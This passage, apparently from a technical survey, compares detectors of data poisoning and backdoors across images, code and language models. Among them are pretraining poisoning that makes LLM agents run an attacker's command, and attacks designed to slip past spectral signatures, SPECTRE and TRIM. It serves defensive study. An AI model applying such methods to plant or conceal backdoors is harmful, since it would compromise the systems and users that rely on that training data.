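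*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* targets clean-label poison. For each example, the rule finds the k nearest neighbors in the representation and discards the example if its label isn't the most common among them. To stop a group of poisoned examples from outvoting the clean ones, k must be more than twice the size of the group. A defender doesn't know that size, but a large k is usually safe. The paper recommends setting k to between one and two times the number of examples in a class.

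The paper compares this vote with two other rules on the same kind of features. The first attack in the table comes from the dog-and-fish experiment, and the second is a later attack of the same type. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a flexible boundary around the examples of a class and flags those outside it.

| Rule | First attack, poison found | First attack, clean removed | Second attack, poison found | Second attack, clean removed |
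|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of k neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

The flexible boundary did worst on both attacks, which supports the case for a simple rule once the features are good. But the vote had an advantage unrelated to capacity, because it uses the labels of neighbours from other classes, while the other two rules use one class at a time. The vote is also simple only when k is large. With k at 5,000, as in the first attack, it averages over as many pictures as a whole class contains, but a vote of one or two neighbours can fit almost any pattern of labels.

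All three rules used clean features, because in both experiments the network had learned them from unpoisoned pictures and only the later fine-tuning data contained poison. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, by contrast, have to use a network trained on the suspect data.

### Poor results on code

Neither detector has done well on poisoned code. Sun and colleagues tested them on the same four datasets and five attacks as KillBadCode, with 1% of the data poisoned and features from a CodeBERT model trained on the poisoned data. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

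| Task | Spectral signatures, recall | Spectral signatures, false positives | Activation clustering, recall | Activation clustering, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 26.1% | 13.2% | 27.2% | 26.2% |
| Clone detection | 1.0% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Code search | 7.4% | 8.9% | 16.8% | 26.8% |
| Code repair | 1.1% | 3.2% | 55.0% | 31.1% |

In five of the eight comparisons, the detector flagged a larger share of clean code than of poisoned code. The 55% for code repair covers five attacks. Activation clustering found about 99% of the poison from two of them and between 14% and 33% from the other three.

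These attacks had triggers, but *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* reports tests on poison without one, in which ordinary requests were paired with insecure code. The best F1 scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both with 20% poison. Spectral signatures scored 0.34 on features from CodeT5+, but at the same poison rate they scored 0.17 on features from AST-T5 and 0.02 on those from CodeBERT, which also wrote much worse code. This only partly fits the view that better models supply better features, because AST-T5 wrote code nearly as well as CodeT5+, yet spectral signatures scored half as high on its features.

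Semgrep, a program without any learned features, beat them all. It searches source code for patterns on hand-written lists of insecure practices, and its F1 score was 0.40 with 5% poison and 0.70 with 20%. The lists described what the attacker had planted, while the networks had learned to write code, so there was no particular reason for their features to separate secure from insecure answers. A rich representation helps only if it captures the difference between poisoned and clean examples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that even with pictures, the features of poisoned and clean examples can overlap when the trigger is subtle.

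### Features from the course of training

A recent detector, Telltale, takes its features from how a network's loss on each example changes during training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, designed it for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell them to developers. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the suspect data and record the loss on every example after each pass.
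2. Discard the record up to the point where training has roughly converged.
3. Compress the rest of each example's loss curve with a small autoencoder made for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a curve by the strength and timing of its fast and slow fluctuations.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN and remove the poisoned group, if there is one.

Earlier loss-based detectors relied on poisoned examples being easy to learn and having a low loss early in training. Gao and colleagues found that whether this holds depends on the attack. The loss on poisoned pictures was always lower than on clean ones for a backdoor that works on any picture, but often higher for a backdoor that works on only one class. In a clean-label attack with 0.05% poison, it was higher throughout. Telltale doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, because it groups loss curves by shape.

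On CIFAR-10, recall was between 97.2% and 99.9% for four kinds of trigger, and the false-positive rate was at most 0.23%. If 1% of the pictures were poisoned with *BadNets*, about 86% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. Across all of Gao and colleagues' tests, which included sound, text and tasks other than classification, recall was at least 95.5% and the false-positive rate was at most 0.61%.

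DBSCAN is the same rule that did worse than chance on the census records in *CatBack*. The data and attacks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Gao and colleagues' plots also suggest that the representation made the difference. Poisoned and clean examples were thoroughly mixed in the plot of raw loss curves but almost completely separate after the transformation.

The method suits image classifiers, which train on the same data dozens of times. Gao and colleagues trained for 120 passes and used roughly the last 30. Developers often pretrain a language model on each document only once, so they get no such loss curve unless they repeatedly stop to measure the loss on the whole dataset.

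### Poison that the network has not learned

These detectors all find poison because a network has learned it, so they should miss poison that the network has not learned. Tran and colleagues' 16 main experiments show this when sorted by how often the attack succeeded before filtering.

| Attack success before filtering | Experiments | Poisoned pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 74% and 83% | 2 | 57 and 24, of 250 each |
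| 88–90% | 3 | 7 to 10 |
| 92–95% | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Above 97% | 8 | 0 |

Telltale's results have a similar pattern. Recall was at least 99.7% for the two triggers that succeeded more than 99% of the time, and about 97% for the two that succeeded 91% and 86% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that some poisoned pictures contributed nothing to the backdoor and so behaved like clean ones.

A detector that relies on a network's response to a trigger therefore needs its features to come from a network with enough capacity to respond. Detectors that look for high losses don't have this requirement.

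Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied when that happens. They trained classifiers to minimise

L(clean) + β·L(poisoned) + λ·Ω(w)

where L is the loss on each group, Ω penalises large weights w, and λ sets the strength of this regularisation. Raising β from 0 to 1 introduces the poison gradually. If the loss on test pictures with the trigger drops as soon as β leaves zero, the classifier learns the backdoor easily.

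Classifiers generally learned the backdoor more slowly the more strongly they were regularised. For a kernel SVM, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, some settings gave high accuracy on clean pictures while the backdoor mostly failed. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings. Cinà and colleagues recommend these settings to developers, since a victim model that ignores the trigger is safe. But they could mislead someone choosing a network as a source of features, because the network would pass every accuracy test even though the trigger might not be prominent in its features.

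### Regularisation and spare capacity in theory

Theory supports a weaker conclusion than that models with more capacity learn more of the poison. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) analyses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the paper's setup, the features of clean examples are pure noise, and their labels, +1 or −1, are unrelated to the features. The attacker shifts a share p of the examples by a distance t in one direction and changes their labels from −1 to +1. The attack succeeds if the trained model's output for a new example with the same shift is above zero.

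When there are many examples and features, the output follows a normal distribution. Let r be the number of features divided by the number of examples. With almost no regularisation and r below 1, the mean is

2pt² / (1 + pt²)

and for small p the variance is close to r/(1 − r). The product pt² also determined how early the linear classifier in the case for simple detectors learned its trigger.

The mean doesn't depend on r, but the variance rises with r because a model with more features per example fits more noise. Extra capacity therefore makes the backdoor less reliable in this setting. With 1% poison and a shift of 3, the mean is 0.165, and the attack succeeds 92% of the time when r is 0.013 (about the ratio for MNIST), 69% when r is 0.1 and 57% when r is 0.5. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

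*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for linear classifiers whose clean data occupy only some of the available dimensions. With enough unused dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger. The two results are compatible because spare capacity helps the attacker when clean data leave it empty but hinders the attacker when noise fills it.

Regularisation also has a less predictable effect than Cinà and colleagues' experiments suggest. Granziol and Flynn report that when an attack is neither trivial nor impossible, more regularisation tends to make it succeed slightly more often, and they saw the same on CIFAR-10. In their formulas, with r at 0.013 and the same poison, raising λ from almost zero to 1 cuts the mean output from 0.165 to 0.086, but it also cuts the standard deviation from 0.118 to 0.059. The success rate therefore rises from 92%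 to 93%.

The difference probably comes from what competes with the trigger. In Granziol and Flynn's model the trigger competes only with noise, which regularisation suppresses about as much as the trigger, whereas in Cinà and colleagues' experiments it competes with the real task. Ridge regression shrinks directions with little variance the most, and a trigger in a few examples has less variance than a feature present in every example.

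*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives a formula for how many poisoned examples it takes to overcome regularisation. In kernel ridge regression, a non-linear relative of the same method, m nearly identical poisoned examples among n affect the output at the trigger in proportion to

m / (nλ + km)

where k measures the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. If k is 1 and nλ is 100, ten poisoned examples have 9% of the maximum effect, 100 have half and 1,000 have 91%. The number of poisoned examples matters here, rather than their share, as long as nλ stays the same. With a fixed λ, though, an attacker would need more of them as the dataset grew.

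### Small proxies for large victims

Training a large language model just to inspect its data is expensive, so a defender would prefer to use a small one as a proxy. This can work only if the small model learns the same poison as the large one. Image detectors offer limited evidence that it does. Deep k-NN worked on eight network architectures, but each network filtered its own data, so none was tested as a proxy. Telltale is intended for companies that sell data, which have to rely on a proxy because they don't know which networks their customers will train. Gao and colleagues argue that any network will do if it can learn the dataset well, and they used ResNet-18 for most tests.

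Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which seems encouraging. The backdoor made models produce gibberish after a trigger, and it took hold at a similar stage of training in all of them. The attack failed with 100 documents. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

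A defender who wants to use this result has to be careful about how much of the data each proxy trains on. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, while a 600-million-parameter model usually trains on 12 billion. Splitting the large dataset into 22 parts and training a small proxy on each would leave about 11 poisoned documents in each part, far fewer than the 100 that failed. Training one small proxy on the whole dataset avoids this and takes roughly a twentieth of the compute needed to train the large model. Souly and colleagues did not test so small a model on so much text, but they did halve and double the usual amount for the two smaller sizes, which had little effect.

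Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) report less encouraging results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The table shows the results for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

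| Parameters | Trigger found in ordinary text | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Cinà and colleagues found a similar difference between two image networks fine-tuned on the same pictures. With 5% poison and ten passes through the data, the attack succeeded on 42% of pictures for ResNet-18 and 72% for the larger ResNet-50. With 15% poison the difference was much smaller, at 88% and 94%.

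The studies differ in what they held constant:

| Study | Poison | Clean data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Same number of documents | Grows with the model | Little or none |
| Hu and colleagues | Same number of documents | Same amount | More susceptible |
| Cinà and colleagues | Same number of pictures | Same amount | More susceptible |

The two results may differ because one planted behaviour was harder to learn than the other. Producing gibberish is easy, and all of Souly and colleagues' models did it so readily that differences between sizes might not have shown. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to survive several further stages of training and work in a format that the poisoned documents did not use. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the smallest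 model still rarely ran the command. A less likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each poisoned example, but the extra clean text in Souly and colleagues' experiments diluted the poison and cancelled this advantage. Their tests with half and double the text suggest that dilution has only a weak effect.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. If so, a small model might learn the poison in pretraining and lose it afterwards, and a detector could still use the model's features from before the loss. Their results also show that a model can learn something without showing it in its behaviour. Even the 4-billion-parameter model seldom ran the command straight after pretraining. It did so more often only after fine-tuning on clean data, which cannot have taught it the trigger.

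None of these studies ran a detector on a small model's features and then trained a large model on the remaining data. Until someone does, the pattern in Tran and colleagues' experiments is the best guide. A small proxy should be good at finding poison that models of any size learn easily, and whatever it misses is likely to be poison that only the larger victim learns.

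## When poisoned and clean examples overlap

Every detector so far relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, in their losses, their words or their features. An attacker can try to make that difference small. Whether more capacity then helps the defender depends on what makes the two groups hard to tell apart. They may overlap in the data itself. They may differ in the data but look alike in the detector's representation. Or they may be separate in the representation, but in a way the decision rule can't pick out.

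### An illustration in two dimensions

Suppose every example has two features. In clean examples, the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The table shows recall for three kinds of poison when the detector flags 1% of clean examples.

| Poisoned examples | Detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First feature raised by 1 | Threshold on the first feature | 9% |
| Second feature raised by 6 | Any rule that uses only the first feature | 1% |
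| Second feature raised by 6 | Threshold on the second feature | 99.99% |
| At distance 5 from the clean average, in all directions | Any straight line | 35% |
| At distance 5 from the clean average, in all directions | Circle around the clean average | 100% |

If poisoning adds only 1 to the first feature, poisoned and clean examples overlap, and no detector can find more than 9% of the poison. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test ranks examples by the ratio of their likelihood under the poisoned distribution to that under the clean one. If x is the first feature, this ratio is e<sup>x − 1/2</sup>, which rises with x. A threshold on x is therefore the best test, and a larger model could not do better.

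If poisoning adds 6 to the second feature, poisoned and clean examples barely overlap, but a detector can't tell them apart if its representation leaves out that feature. Extra capacity helps here only if it goes into the representation, where adding that one feature raises recall from 1% to almost 100%.

When the poison forms a ring around the clean examples, a straight line can cut off only part of the ring, even though both features are available. A more flexible rule helps because it can bend around the clean examples, but the right shape matters more than capacity. A circle around the clean average is only a threshold on distance, with VC dimension 1, compared with 3 for a straight line. Extra capacity helps a defender who doesn't know the right shape but has labelled examples to learn it from.

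Poisoned and clean examples can overlap even in a representation that includes every feature. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes poison that changes how features occur together, which a detector would miss if it checked each feature separately. A detector that uses the joint probabilities of all pairs of features could find it. However, 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and finding poison hidden in combinations of three would require checking about 166 million combinations.

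Training can also merge the poisoned and clean groups. According to *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a network pushes all examples with the same label, including poisoned ones, towards the same average features. Features from a network that fits its labels very closely may therefore be worse for detection, although spectral signatures succeed on images, which shows that the merging is often incomplete.

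### The failure of latent separability

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in the model's latent space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed this separation for six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned pictures. They then designed two attacks that suppress it.

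They tested four detectors on all eight attacks. Besides spectral signatures and activation clustering, they used SCAn, which tests statistically whether a class contains two groups, and SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to keep the poison from distorting its estimate of normal features. The table shows each detector's recall.

| Detector | Six existing attacks | First new attack | Second new attack |
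|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE flagged only 0.2% of clean pictures under the existing attacks, and none of those attacks succeeded more than 7.7% of the time against a model retrained on the remaining data. The new attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time after the same filtering and retraining.

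The decision rule mattered a great deal even for the existing attacks. On one of them, activation clustering and SCAn found no poison, spectral signatures found 53.8% and SPECTRE found 96.4%. Qi and colleagues tested each detector on features from the same two networks and reported its better result. The features separated poisoned and clean examples well enough, but every rule except SPECTRE's missed much or all of the poison.

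It is less clear why the detectors failed on the new attacks. Using knowledge of which pictures were poisoned, Qi and colleagues found the straight boundary that best separated them from clean pictures in the network's features. The two groups were much closer together than under ordinary attacks, but some difference remained. Part of that difference may be chance, because the network had 64 features and there were only 150 poisoned pictures. Even 150 clean pictures picked at random from a class of about 5,000 would have an average about 0.7 standard deviations from the rest, measured along the direction that best separates them.

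SPECTRE's complete failure on the second attack probably has a simpler cause, which is that it chose the wrong class. It removes pictures only from the class it ranks as most suspicious, and it removes 1.5 times as many as were poisoned, here 225. Removing 225 pictures at random from the right class would catch six or seven poisoned ones on average, but SPECTRE caught none in any of three runs. On traffic signs, it also caught none of the poison from three of four ordinary attacks.

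Larger representations did not reliably improve detection. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-16, which has 512 features, and MobileNet-V2, which has 1,280. Activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE found no poison with either network. Spectral signatures found more than half of the poison with VGG-16, but only about 3% with MobileNet-V2.

### Clean-label poison with ordinary losses

Clean-label poison can also blend in with clean data. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched 500 poisoned pictures for the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed. That subset contained only about 8% of the pictures when the victim model trained from scratch, but about 90% when it retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

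Recall can be misleading. If only 40 of 500 poisoned pictures are effective, a detector that finds the other 460 has a recall of 92% but doesn't stop the attack.

During training, the effective poisoned pictures could lie inside either of the two classes involved or on the border between them. They were not the pictures with the highest loss or the ones the model was least confident about. When Yang and colleagues dropped pictures by either measure, they lost many clean ones and could not eliminate the effective poison.

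They had more success with gradients, which describe how an example's loss would change if the model's internal values changed slightly. For each picture, they used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the network's last layer. In a standard classifier, this is

W<sup>T</sup>(p − y)

where W is the last layer's weights, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss is −log of the probability for the labelled class, so it ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose that the model gives two pictures labelled "frog" a probability of 0.5 for "frog", but gives the rest to "deer" for one and "aeroplane" for the other. Their losses are identical, but their gradients differ.

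After the first few training passes, the gradients of effective poisoned pictures became unlike those of other pictures in their class, and unlike one another. Yang and colleagues' method repeatedly picks a set of representative pictures in each class, assigns every picture to the representative with the nearest gradient, and drops any representative to which no other picture was assigned.

Without a defence, one attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 45% of the time. The mildest version of the method cut this to 2.3%, compared with 10% for spectral signatures and 11% for activation clustering, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. The overlap therefore came largely from the representation. The better representation was also small, since for CIFAR-10 these gradients depend on only ten probabilities, while a ResNet-18 computes 512 features.

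The method assumes that effective poison is scattered, whereas spectral signatures assume that it shares a direction. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that poison with similar gradients could evade their method, though they think such poison would take a lot of resources to make and perhaps be less effective.

### A filter that removes the wrong points

In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, a filter can make an attack worse. TRIM, a standard filter, fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest errors and fits it again, repeating until the selection stops changing. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the poisoned points lie close to the clean ones. TRIM rejected several clean points and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting model was further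 from the correct line than one trained without a filter.

The simplest regression, estimating an average, shows how this happens. Suppose that clean values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 20% of the data are poisoned points with a value of 1. The estimate from all the data is 0.2. Every poisoned point has an error of 0.8, but 43% of clean points have larger errors. Given the correct poisoning rate, TRIM removes the 20% of points with the largest errors, all of which are clean. Two-thirds of the removed points lie below the estimate, so removing them raises it to 0.34. After several more rounds, the estimate settles at about 0.44, so its error is more than twice what it would be without a filter.

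A histogram would easily reveal the poison in this example as a spike at 1. TRIM misses the spike because it uses only the size of each point's error. If the attacker spread the poisoned values out, the spike would disappear and the poisoned and clean points would overlap in the data itself.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM and two other defences on datasets about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. When the attack gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences left a linear model less accurate than it would have been with no defence. Some of this damage may come from the filters' settings, which made them reject 40% of the data however much of it was poisoned. When little of the data was poisoned, even a perfect filter would have discarded many clean points.

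*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for world models, which predict what will happen after an agent acts. The attack did more damage when the defender used TRIM, and the suggested explanation is again that TRIM removed clean data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own filter, BayesClean, also estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction, and rejects points that are far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It doesn't need to know the share of poison. It did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, but neural networks were still harder to protect than linear models. The filter is still a linear model, so the improvement came from using a different score rather than a larger detector.

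### Large detectors trained on the poison

Labelled examples of the poison should make detection much easier, since a large classifier can then learn whatever difference exists between poisoned and clean examples. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train in Vain*, using poison meant to protect published code. The poisoned programs still run normally, but models trained on them become worse at programming. One model solved 31% of test problems before fine-tuning, 38% after fine-tuning on clean code and 20% after fine-tuning on code that was 10% poisoned.

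Xiao and colleagues trained a CodeBERT classifier on 100,000 labelled examples, half of them poisoned. They found no useful threshold, because any that raised recall also flagged too much clean code. They report a false-positive rate of 100% and an accuracy of 10.39%.

These two figures are hard to interpret. If half of the test examples were poisoned too, the classifier was wrong nine times out of ten, and a defender could get a good detector by flipping its predictions. More likely, about a tenth of the test examples were poisoned and the classifier flagged everything. In that case, the accuracy shows only that the threshold was bad. An AUC would show whether the classifier ranked poisoned code above clean code.

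Xiao and colleagues say that the result does not make the poison undetectable. Two other detectors did better than chance on the same data, but neither removed enough poison to be of much use. With 10% poison, activation clustering flagged 72% of poisoned and 42% of clean programs, while KillBadCode flagged 41% and 24%.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure with language models in *Phantom Transfer*. In their experiments, neither a judge model given a description of the attack nor a classifier trained on the poison reliably stopped the poison's effect.

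### What overlap costs the attacker

Some defenders reply that poison has to change the trained model, so an attacker who makes it more like clean data should also make it weaker. Measurements by Qi and colleagues allow a direct check. The researchers varied how strongly their first attack suppressed the separation between poisoned and clean examples, while keeping the number of mislabelled pictures at 150.

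| Suppression | Attack success, no filter | SPECTRE's recall | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Low | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Medium | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| High | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| Highest | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

More overlap weakened the attack, but it weakened the detector much more. Raising overlap from the lowest setting to the high one cut the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points without a filter but increased it by 69 points with one. Where success with the filter is slightly above the unfiltered rate, the difference probably reflects variation between training runs. Raising overlap beyond the high setting didn't help the attacker further, because SPECTRE already found no poisoned examples there.

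Suppression reduced the second attack's success even less. With the same triggers but no suppression, the attack succeeded every time, and SPECTRE found 94.7% of its poison. With suppression, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, and SPECTRE found none. Success fell further on larger photographs, from 93.1% to 60.8% for the first attack and from 98.3% to 85.7% for the second. The attacker also had to alter two or three times as many pictures in the main experiments, and both attacks became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled pictures rose to 1,000.

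Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same trade-off in regression. Poisoned points that stayed close to clean data each did less damage, so the attacker needed more of them. They argue that adding more may be easy in practice, because training data often come from many identical sensors and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many.

The reply is more useful as advice on what to measure. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that an attacker can freely hide many differences, but not the poisoned examples' combined influence on the model. Their detector for pictures paired with text therefore compares each pair with the rest of the dataset instead of checking whether it is plausible by itself. One of its six features measures how closely a picture's text matches the texts of the most similar pictures. Others detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or whose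 removal makes a text fit its neighbours better. The features come from ready-made networks, so the defender doesn't have to train the victim model first.

Over 19 attack set-ups, the detector found 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and flagged 5.4% of clean examples. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after filtering. But some attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector got past it, and it also removed examples from datasets with no poison. An attack may need to have some combined effect on the model, but that effect may not have to appear in these six features.

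Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the reply in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They assume that the order of clean examples carries no information, and prove that any effective attack then leaves a statistical trace that a reasonably fast test can detect. In experiments on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the test's error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the best existing method's. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results, since it establishes only that the test is better than guessing at telling a poisoned source from a clean one.

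The two-feature illustration shows how weak such a guarantee can be for someone who wants to remove the poison. Suppose that 1% of 250,000 examples have their first feature raised by 1. This moves the feature's average by 0.01, while chance moves it by only about 0.002, so a defender who knows the clean average can be almost certain that the data are poisoned. But the best detector for individual examples finds only 9% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 1%, and more than 90% of the examples it flags are clean. Detecting the shift also requires a very accurate estimate of the clean average, and estimating it to within 0.002 would take about 250,000 clean examples.

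## Fitting a detector with little clean data and an unknown attack

Few defenders have 250,000 examples they know are clean. Someone usually has to check each one, so detectors that use a clean reference set are often designed for between 100 and a few thousand. The defender also has to build the detector before knowing what the attacker has done. A more flexible detector needs more clean examples and more information about the attack.

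### Learning the accidents of a small sample

A detector overfits a small reference set when it learns details found only in those examples. New clean examples lack these details, so the detector flags them. The defender can raise the threshold until the false alarms stop, but the detector may then miss unfamiliar poison.

The sum-of-squares detector in the opening example was given the average and spread of every feature, but a real detector has to estimate them. Suppose it scores each example by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the clean average after rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. With 200 features, it must estimate 200 averages and 20,100 variances and covariances.

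If the features are normally distributed, there are d of them and the reference set has n examples, the reference examples' own scores average d(n − 1)/n. The scores of new clean examples average

d × (n + 1)/n × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2)

The table compares the two. The last column gives the distance between the average scores of poisoned and new clean examples, in standard deviations of the new clean scores. The poison here is shifted by ten standard deviations along one direction.

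| Features | Reference examples | Score, reference | Score, new clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 300 | 99.7 | 151.5 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 300 | 199.3 | 612 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 199.9 | 214 | 4.8 |

With 200 features and 300 examples, no reference example can score above 298, so a defender who set the threshold at the highest reference score would flag almost every new clean example. Setting the threshold on fresh clean examples would stop the false alarms, but the gap would be only 2.8, compared with 5 for a detector built with the true averages and covariances.

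### A bound on false alarms

Vladimir Vapnik's standard generalisation bound connects sample size and capacity for any kind of detector. Let F be the false-positive rate on new clean data and F₀ the share of the n reference examples that the detector flags. With probability at least 1 − δ, every detector in a class with VC dimension h satisfies

F ≤ F₀ + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

With 500 reference examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.16 when h is 1, 0.35 when h is 10 and 0.82 when h is 100. So a threshold on one fixed score, for which h is 1, could flag no reference examples and still flag up to 16% of new clean data. When h is 100 the limit is 82%, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing the square root to 0.05 would take about 5,900 examples when h is 1 and 400,000 when h is 100.

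Real detectors often do much better than the bound, because it covers the worst possible data. The bound also covers only false positives. The reference set contains no poison, so it can't be used to measure recall, and a detector that never flags anything satisfies the bound.

Testing a detector on separate clean data gives a bound on its false-positive rate that doesn't depend on the detector's capacity. If a detector is fixed before the test and flags 5 of 500 new clean examples, its false-positive rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence.

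Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, mention a case where a smaller reference set made a detector less accurate. The detector, De-Pois, assumes by default that 20% of the training data has been verified. Its accuracy and F1 score both fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, this is a drop from 10,000 verified images to 250.

### Confusion training

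One way to use a small reference set is to stop a model from learning the task, so that it can fit only the poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call this confusion training. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on suspect examples with their given labels, together with reference examples that have random wrong labels. Give the reference examples more weight.
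3. Draw new wrong labels at every step.
4. Drop the examples with the highest loss and repeat on the rest for several rounds, so that poison makes up a growing share.
5. Look for classes that the attacker may have targeted, and flag the examples in them whose labels the network still predicts.

The wrong labels break the link between ordinary features and classes but not the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, because no reference example contains the trigger. Drawing new labels each time keeps the network from memorising them. If the labels were fixed, a large network could fit both sets completely, and the detector would flag everything. The reference examples don't need correct labels, since the network from the first step can supply them.

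With 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures, recall across 11 attacks ranged from 96.0% to 100%, and the false-positive rate ranged from 0.3% to 3.5%. With 250 clean pictures, the lowest recall was 84.3% and the highest false-positive rate was 21.4%. The smaller set represents ordinary pictures less well, so the network retains some of its ability to do the task and fits more clean examples.

One of the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress latent separability produced the most false positives. If 0.3% of the data were poisoned, precision for that attack would be about 8% with 2,000 reference pictures and 1.3% with 250. Retraining after filtering still worked well, even with the smaller reference set. Accuracy was at least 91.7%, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time on average.

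The network's architecture also mattered. Qi and colleagues had stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but frequent failures with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, even after tuning the settings for each. They think these two are harder to train, VGG-16 because it has no skip connections and DenseNet-121 because it is too deep.

Their tests also complicate the evidence on overlapping features. SPECTRE, which had found 6.9% and 0% of the poison from the two attacks in the earlier study, found 90.2% and 77.8% in theirs. The larger network may be part of the reason. For one of the attacks, Qi and colleagues show that the features of a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters separated poisoned from clean pictures much better than those of a ResNet-20 with 270,000. On traffic signs, however, SPECTRE found none of this poison even with ResNet-18.

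### Opposing losses on two datasets

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector by alternating two opposing steps. One lowers a loss on the reference set, and the other raises a loss on the suspect data. The two steps roughly cancel for clean examples, because both sets contain similar clean data. Only the suspect data contain poison, so nothing offsets the rise in the loss on poisoned examples, and the detector flags examples with a high loss.

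The loss on the reference set is the variance of the network's class scores, so computing it requires no labels. Lowering this loss makes the network give every class a similar score.

A large network can defeat this scheme by memorising which examples belong to which set. Its loss is then low on every reference example and high on every suspect one, whether clean or poisoned. Rare poison is also a problem, because most batches contain little of it and the loss on poisoned examples barely rises.

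Pan and colleagues address both problems with a second, much smaller network. It has two layers and 128 hidden units, and its input is the class scores from a model trained on the suspect data. It learns to distinguish suspect from reference examples and picks out the most suspicious-looking ones in each batch. The main detector then raises the loss only on these. With 5% *BadNets* poison, the small network raised recall from 39.0% to 99.5%. It helped less at 20% poison, where there was more poison to learn from and the main detector already found 96.6% by itself.

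With 1,000 clean pictures, ASSET's recall on CIFAR-10 ranged from 90.7% to 100% across seven attacks, and its false-positive rate was at most 8.1%. The table shows how the size of the reference set affected both detectors on BadNets and on the blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture.

| Detector | Clean pictures | *BadNets* recall | *BadNets* false positives | Blended recall | Blended false positives |
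|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 1.6% |
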